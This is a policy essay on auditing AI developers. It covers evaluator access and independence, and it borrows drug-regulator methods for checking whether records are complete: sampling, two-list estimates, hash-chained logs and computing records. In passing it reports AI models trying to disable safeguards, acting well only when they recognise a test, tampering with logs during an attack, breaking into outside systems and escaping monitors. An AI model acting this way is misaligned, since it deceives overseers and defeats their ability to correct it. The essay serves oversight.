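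In any of these proposals, the exact wording on records will matter as much as which evaluators are admitted. A right to "evaluate" a model might mean only a right to run it, which would not let an evaluator read the messages about an ignored alert. The safest approach would be to copy the rule for nuclear inspectors and list records, premises and activities separately. The law could then impose a daily fine for refusing access, even if no one had shown that the model was dangerous.

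### Does access produce evidence?

An evaluator can work inside a company with full access to its systems and still learn very little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and discusses how to ensure that the results of such access are useful. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

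Suppose a company's monitoring tool has flagged three cases in which a model tried to switch off a safeguard. An evaluator with full access can confirm the number, but the number is little help in judging risk unless somebody knows how many attempts the tool misses. The evaluator could plant 100 attempts and count how many the tool catches. If it catches 90, there were probably three or four real attempts. If it catches five, there were more like 60. The company's files would look the same in both cases, so only the experiment could distinguish them. METR has already run a stress test of monitors with OpenAI, and the two have a preliminary agreement to do another.

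Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because most of the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own safety policy without anyone knowing whether the policy worked.

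Cotra proposes that outside evaluators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that scientists elsewhere can reach their own conclusions. Competitors could also learn which safety methods work, which is hard to arrange privately. This is the best reply to the objection that access is not evidence, because access is then only the start of an investigation. But it depends on companies agreeing to publication, and Anthropic's redactions in November show how reluctant even a willing company can be. A company could offer to release the redacted evidence after a fixed delay, when it would be less useful to rivals.

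### Whose side are the evaluators on?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has close ties to Anthropic, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR's evaluators would often fail that standard.

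Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. The second point answers the question of timing, but a reader judging the investigation's report would still want to know about the marriage.

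Another objection is political. Critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI catastrophes, and someone who already believes that AI may kill everybody might read ambiguous evidence as alarming. This is nearly the opposite of the worry that evaluators are too friendly to the companies, although both criticisms could apply to the same person.

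METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that METR is not too friendly with the companies it evaluates. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that relationships with companies affected its process and some of its judgement calls. Outsiders cannot measure that effect unless METR publishes its evidence.

The best remedy is to use several evaluators with different backgrounds and give them some of the same questions. Anthropic has started to do this by engaging Accenture and talking to Hugging Face, which was attacked by an OpenAI model and has little reason to be lenient. If Accenture and METR read the same 200 incident records and disagreed about 40 of them, outsiders would learn something about both evaluators. Evaluators should also disclose personal relationships and wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed.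 OpenAI's protocols already cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

### Would government evaluators be more independent?

Government testers don't rely on a developer's goodwill for their jobs, but they do answer to politicians. The US testing center described in the previous section is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center is an independent division of the Commerce Department, and the AP's report says the request raises concerns about its independence.

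An administration that wants American AI companies to move fast might prefer not to hear that a model is unsafe. It might also find problems more readily at a company whose chief executive has criticised the president. Either could happen without anyone ordering a tester to change a result, because an official who knows what the White House wants may choose easier tests. The same worry applies to all three bills in Congress, since each would put its new regulator in the Commerce Department.

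In the center's defence, an informal reporting line does not show that anyone altered a finding, and an elected government has good reason to want to know quickly about a model that can break into banks or help make a weapon. Congress could protect the testers by giving their director a fixed term and requiring them to publish their methods and results within a set time. The testers could also record every White House request about a particular company. Private evaluators would still be useful as a second opinion, because a company and an administration are less likely to both want a finding hidden than either one is alone.

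### Too few people

METR's six evaluators are very few for a company the size of Anthropic. If each read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, they would need 49 working days to get through the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July. Even the 65 or so federal examiners at JPMorgan missed the warnings about the London Whale.

Qualified evaluators are also scarce. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been close-knit, and that former employees of the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. The evaluators with the fewest ties to the industry may therefore know the least about how to test a model. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and all six signatories of the accord promised to have an auditor by the end of the year. The rush to meet that deadline could leave some companies with auditors who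 can check paperwork but can't tell whether a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

AI tools can do much of the reading, provided the evaluators choose the tool and check a sample of its work by hand. Auditors don't all need the same skills. Someone from a firm like Accenture can check whether staff responded to alerts on time, which leaves the scarcer specialists free to study checkpoints. The NRC's resident inspector program also started small, though it had a government budget to fund its growth.

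### Would the largest companies benefit?

Requirements like these are easier for rich companies to meet. Suppose hosting evaluators costs $5 million a year in staff time, security and computing. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue would spend about 0.01 percent of it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend a tenth. A company that helps to write such a law could therefore burden its smaller rivals much more than itself, relative to revenue. The simplest answer is a revenue threshold. If the duty applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as the heaviest duties in the state laws do, the same cost would be at most 1 percent of revenue.

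Large companies could also benefit if a voluntary scheme persuades legislators that they don't need to act. Ough suggests that this is partly why Amodei's proposal might last longer than earlier safety promises. OpenAI's record is a reason for caution, since in 2023 it announced a unit to work on controlling very powerful AI and dissolved it within a year.

Amodei has asked governments to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment, which a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would not do. But Anthropic also drafted a bill that would have made it hard for the government to block a model. Legislators can support embedded evaluators without supporting Anthropic's bill, and they could use the voluntary programs to learn what to require. If Transluce publishes a list of the records that OpenAI refused to show it, Congress will know which records to name in the law.

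## How can a regulator tell whether the records are complete and genuine?

A legal right to see an AI developer's test logs doesn't guarantee that the logs are complete or unaltered. Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades. A drug company tests its own products and sends the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose inspectors can visit the laboratory and compare those results with the original data.

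### What a drug inspector looks for

Drug laboratories often use chromatographs, machines that separate a sample into its ingredients and measure each one. The software that runs the machine should keep an audit trail, which FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) defines as a secure, time-stamped computer record that lets a reader reconstruct how someone created, changed or deleted data.

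Suppose a company reports that its tablets contain 99 percent of the labelled dose, and the permitted range is 95 to 105 percent. An inspector recalculates the figure from the original measurement and also gets 99 percent. The inspector then looks through every test the machine ran that day and finds two earlier tests of the same batch, at 91 and 93 percent. The reported figure was accurate, but the company had left out two failures.

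FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), the instructions for inspecting plants before the agency approves a drug, names each of these checks. A result has "factual integrity" if the original data produce the reported figure, and "contextual integrity" if the surrounding records also support it. Missing batch records or unexplained losses of ingredients can cast doubt on contextual integrity. For example, if a plant used enough of an ingredient for twelve batches but has records of only ten, it may have thrown away two failed batches.

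The FDA prohibits "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until the product passes. A company may disregard a result if it investigates and documents a sound scientific reason, but it must keep the result on file. FDA guidance applies the same rule to tests that an analyst stopped partway. It also recommends that the people responsible for the data not be able to alter files, and that laboratories number their blank forms and account for every one.

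Inspectors still find many violations. In October 2025 they compared two records of the same instrument at Ava, a drug maker in Illinois. According to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-64* (2026), the audit trail was blank from 23 to 30 September, but the usage log listed drug tests that week. An analyst said the system often crashed. Crashes could be an innocent explanation for the gap, but Ava had not properly worked out what they had affected.

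Ava's analysts also ran "trial injections" of real samples, supposedly to check the equipment. In one case, the trial results fell outside the permitted range, and Ava reported only a repeat test that fell inside it. One of the company's written procedures required such trials and excluded them from the raw data, so an analyst could follow the procedure and still hide a failure. In July, FDA (2026) told another company, Spa de Soleil, that the company had resampled and retested until it got passing results.

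An audit trail can show that staff altered results. *Comprehensive Data Manipulation* reports that at the Czech company Interpharm Praha, more than 5,000 of about 9,000 audit trail entries recorded deletions, manual adjustments of results and similar actions. But the trail covers only what people do inside the software. At Tentamus, a testing laboratory in India, an inspector saw staff trying to remove two garbage bags of torn-up test records. FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-47* (2026) adds that staff wrote results in personal diaries and that the inspector watched a manager backdate a record by five months. Tentamus replied that the validation documents in the bags did not concern drugs for the United States. FDA answered that the laboratory used the same procedures and equipment for every customer.

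### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, is the best-known case of false drug data. To find out how long a drug lasts, a company stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, for example after three, six and nine months. In February 2006 FDA inspectors at Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant found hundreds of these samples in refrigerators. Cold usually slows a drug's breakdown, so the samples could have looked more stable than the same drug on a pharmacy shelf. The logbooks did not show which samples were in the refrigerators or for how long, though Ranbaxy later estimated that they had been there for between 2 and 201 days.

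Ranbaxy and a consultant compared the company's reports with its raw data, and FDA (2009), a letter to the chief executive, describes the results. All 171 test reports on one group of refrigerated samples had wrong dates, and Ranbaxy had copied 122 values incorrectly. In many cases it had run tests due in different months on the same day or within a few days of each other. According to the company's check, every result in that group was within the permitted limits, but a passing result from a refrigerated sample is poor evidence of shelf life.

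Ranbaxy sent FDA two corrected sets of reports on the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Some dates and results differed between the sets, and only one set mentioned the refrigerators. In March 2008 inspectors also found production records signed by employees who had not been at the plant on the dates recorded.

FDA stopped its ordinary scientific review of any application that relied on data from Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib site until it had settled whether the data were reliable, with exceptions for public health. It did this instead of trying to separate good data from bad one figure at a time. As a result, Ranbaxy had to do much of the work of showing that the data were reliable, and it bore the cost of the delay.

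In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts, which included making intentionally false statements to the government (Eban, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*, 2013). The company agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013).

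Inspectors may share the credit with Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive who had filed a whistleblower lawsuit and was due about $49 million of the settlement. Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013) reports that Thakur's lawyer called him "the original source" of the information behind the government's earlier actions. FDA still had to inspect the plant to turn a tip into evidence. The trouble continued after the penalty, and FDA barred drugs from two more Ranbaxy plants within nine months of the plea, according to its *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*.

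### How many records to check

FDA inspectors recalculate only some results. Their instructions let them choose important data sets or draw some at random. Choosing works well when inspectors know where problems usually occur. Random sampling also covers data nobody suspects, and it lets a regulator calculate its chance of catching a problem.

Suppose that 2 percent of a company's records misdescribe what happened. A record drawn at random then has a 0.98 chance of being accurate, and the chance that n such records are all accurate is 0.98^n. The chance of finding at least one bad record is therefore 1 − 0.98^n. To make that 95 percent, the regulator needs 0.98^n = 0.05, which gives:

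n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

Checking 149 records is enough, and the number is nearly the same whether the company has 10,000 records or 10 million. It rises quickly as bad records become rarer:

| Share of records that are wrong | Records to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 149 records are accurate, the regulator can be fairly confident that fewer than 2 percent of the full set are wrong. A set of 100,000 could still contain almost 2,000 wrong records.

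The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad record they read. If the reviewer misses half of them, 149 checks give only a 78 percent chance of catching one. It also assumes that the regulator draws each record separately. If an inspector instead picks three days and reads about 50 records from each, and all the bad records come from 2 percent of days, the chance of catching one is about 6 percent. The regulator should also draw the sample itself, after the company has handed over a fixed list of records.

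Random samples can miss rare but serious cases, so it is better to search every record for a specific sign of them, such as a ruptured inflator or a connection to an outside network. Of the 1,729 deaths and injuries that Honda failed to report to NHTSA, eight involved ruptured Takata air bags, Nawaguna (2015) reported. A random sample of 149 of those 1,729 cases would have had about an even chance of including any of the eight. The six test runs in which Claude broke into outside systems were rarer still.

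The most serious limit is that a sample can include only records that exist. If a death had been missing from Honda's database, even a large random sample of the company's reports would not have uncovered it.

### Comparing the company's list with somebody else's

To estimate how many events are missing, a regulator can use a second list that the company did not make. Suppose a robotaxi company reports 80 crashes, police and insurers together list 50, and 40 crashes appear on both lists. The company therefore reported 40 of the 50 crashes that outsiders knew about, or 80 percent. If it also reported 80 percent of all crashes, its 80 reports imply a total of 100:

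80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100

The company missed about 20 crashes. Ten of them are on the outside list, so the regulator can ask about them individually. The other ten or so are on neither list, and the regulator knows of them only through the estimate. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They mark some, release them and see how many of the next catch are marked.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a crash on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. Crash lists usually break this assumption, because both the company and the police are more likely to hear about a bad crash. Here is a case with the same three numbers but a very different total:

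| | Actual crashes | Company reports | Outside sources list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 60 | 57 | 40 | 38 |
| Minor | 115 | 23 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 175 | 80 | 50 | 40 |

The formula still gives 100, but the company has missed 95 crashes, nearly all of them minor. A regulator can correct for this by estimating serious and minor crashes separately, which in this example gives exactly 60 serious and 115 minor crashes. The estimate will also be too low if the company learns of crashes from the police, since some crashes will then be on both lists only because the police told the company about them.

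The estimate can also be too high. This happens if a company settles minor crashes on the spot so that nobody calls the police, which shrinks the overlap. Failing to match two records of the same crash also raises the estimate. If a clerk misses five of the 40 matches, it rises from 100 to 114. NHTSA's crash data make matching harder because early reports may be unverified and several can concern one crash, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out.

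Public health researchers have made such comparisons for ordinary road crashes:

- In Malawi, police recorded 0.075 road deaths per 1,000 people a year and hospitals 0.051. The two-list estimate in *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* was 0.192 to 0.209, so police had recorded fewer than two in five.
- In Bamako, Mali, the estimated number of people killed or hurt was twice the police figure and four times the figure from health facilities, according to *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa*.
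- On a road in Pakistan, police had recorded only 27 of the 119 deaths that researchers found by matching police, ambulance and hospital records. *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries* also reports that allowing looser matches between nameless records removed 4 deaths and 73 injuries from the totals.

These studies show how incomplete an official list can be, but they are weak evidence about robotaxis in Texas. Police in rich countries often record nearly all road deaths, as the Bamako study notes, and a robotaxi usually detects when it has hit something.

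The American comparisons are less exact. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through telemetry, but it did not publish how many, so nobody can calculate an overlap. It also found that most of the rival carmakers it questioned relied mainly on customers' claims. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, found evidence that Honda was not filing its reports properly. Honda had known of the omissions since 2011 but took three years to act, according to Claims Journal's *Feds End Honda Probe for Failing to Report Deaths, Injuries* (2016). No two-list estimate for Tesla's crash reports appears to be public, although NHTSA could attempt one with police and insurance records as part of its audit of Tesla's late reports.

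### A log that shows when someone has changed it

A company can also make a log that is hard to alter without being noticed. The usual method relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same hash.

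In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text together with the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain for three runs of a safety test, with invented codes much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, run 1, fail | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:30, run 2, fail | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | 10:00, run 3, pass | b204 | 59fa |

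At 10:01 the developer sends the last hash, 59fa, to the regulator. The regulator learns nothing about the test from the hash, so the developer gives away no secrets.

A month later, someone at the company changes entry 2 from "fail" to "pass". The new text has a different hash, say e83d, which no longer matches the b204 stored in entry 3. The person could update entry 3, but then entry 3's hash would change too, say to 11d7. When the regulator asks for the log and recalculates the chain, it gets 11d7 instead of 59fa and knows that somebody has altered the log. Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain.

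A hash chain works as a check only if someone outside the company holds the last hash, because the company could otherwise rebuild the whole chain undetected. Even then, if the company sends a hash once a day at midnight, its staff can rewrite that day's entries until midnight.

A hash chain can't show whether the company logged every event. If the developer had never recorded run 2, the log would contain only runs 1 and 3, and every hash would be correct. If an engineer had typed "pass" for a failed run, the chain would preserve the false entry. A hash chain would not have filled the blank week at Ava or recovered what Tentamus's staff wrote in their diaries. Regulators need some other record, such as Ava's usage log, to discover that an event was never logged.

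### Finding missing AI tests in computing records

For AI tests, that other record could be the developer's record of computing use. Every test run uses chips, and a program called a scheduler normally records which job used which chips and for how long. In the earlier example, a developer ran a test ten times and reported only the best run. If each run takes six hours on one chip, the scheduler would have recorded 60 chip-hours for a test that should have needed six. The regulator could then ask about the other 54, and the developer would have to explain them, though there might be a good reason, such as a fault in the test software.

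The regulator can also compare the amount of text in the transcripts with the developer's token counts, since developers often count the tokens that a model reads and writes. If the transcripts of a test contain 40 million tokens but the system that ran the model counted 64 million, more than a third of the text is missing.

A regulator has to make these comparisons job by job. A developer with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so the nine unreported runs would take up about 0.002 percent of one day's capacity and would not show in a total. A secret training run that used 10,000 chips for a month would be much easier to spot, because it would take 7.2 million chip-hours, which should appear in the electricity bill.

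A dishonest developer could give a test a misleading job name. To counter this, the regulator can draw its random sample from the scheduler's list instead of the test log, and ask what each sampled job was and where its output is. A test missing from the log can still turn up in this sample. If 2 percent of the jobs were unlogged tests, 149 draws would again have a 95 percent chance of including one, provided the regulator could recognise it.

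The scheduler's records also belong to the developer, so they are not fully independent. Records from a cloud provider, an electricity supplier or an outside testing firm like Irregular would be better, because the developer would need that company's help to falsify them.

Much of FDA's advice would apply directly to AI developers. A developer could assign each run a number before it starts and later account for every run, including those that crashed. It could save each transcript as the run ends, and keep the people who run tests from deleting the logs. Models also need to be prevented from altering the logs, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with them. If the logging system had sent its latest hash every minute to a computer the agents could not reach, any change to older entries would have been detectable.

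The two-list estimate works less well for AI incidents. Victims often don't notice a break-in, so the outside list may be very short. If a developer lists 20 incidents, outsiders list three, and only one is on both lists, the estimate is 60 incidents, but one more match would cut it to 30.

### Letting an AI read the logs

An AI will have to do most of the reading, and it will make mistakes. Suppose a developer hands over one million transcripts, of which 100 contain a real incident. An AI that catches 90 percent of incidents and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless transcripts would flag 90 transcripts with real incidents and about 10,000 harmless ones. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about 840 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work, which is feasible for a small team.

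It is harder to learn about the ten incidents that the AI missed, because a random sample of 149 unflagged transcripts would almost certainly contain none of them. The regulator would learn more by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the AI catches, as an evaluator can do with a company's monitoring tool.

A regulator can also have two AIs search the same transcripts and apply the two-list formula to what they find. If one finds 80 incidents, the other finds 50, and 40 are the same, the estimated total is again 100. But two AIs with similar training may miss the same incidents, which makes the estimate too low. A second AI might well have missed the Mythos 5 incident, just as Anthropic's monitors did. Pairing an AI reader with a plain search for connections to outside networks would give two lists that are closer to independent.

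### The staff and money this takes

There are few published figures for what it costs a regulator to read raw data, so these estimates are rough. Checking 149 records at an hour each would take one person about four weeks. If transcripts average 20,000 tokens and an AI can read a million tokens for $1, reading one million transcripts would cost $20,000. Reading all 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would cost about $9.6 million, so a regulator would want to start with a cheaper scan. A unit of ten specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $2.5 million a year.

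A lack of skills probably limits regulators more than a lack of money. An FDA inspection team can include both field investigators and staff from the agency's drug center. The agency's instructions say it is essential to ask the scientists reviewing the application, before the inspection, which measurements matter most. An AI regulator would similarly need people who can trace deleted files and people who can recognize suspicious test results. The American testing center has a small staff who already have their own tests to run.

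Regulators can make companies arrange much of the checking themselves. FDA told Ava to have independent experts review five years of trial injections, and to commit to at least two years of annual audits by a consultant. NHTSA's consent order required two outside audits of Honda's reporting. Honda had to let NHTSA publish the findings and could not claim that any part was confidential, according to NHTSA. The company usually chooses and pays such auditors, so the regulator should still check a sample of their work.

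Whistleblowers are another cheap source of evidence. Thakur's reward for reporting Ranbaxy came out of the company's settlement, and the government kept the rest. He could claim it because government health programs had paid for the drugs. An engineer at an AI company that sells little to the government might have no similar claim.

Even a good inspection can take too long. FDA finished inspecting Ava on 21 October 2025 and sent its warning letter almost six months later. That may be tolerable for a drug that a company will make for twenty years, but an AI developer could have replaced its model in the meantime. FDA works faster when a company is waiting for approval. Inspectors must pass on their concerns within two business days of finishing, and within 20 the agency's field office must recommend whether to approve the drug. The company can't sell the drug until FDA approves it, so a gap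 in the records delays the company as well as the regulator.
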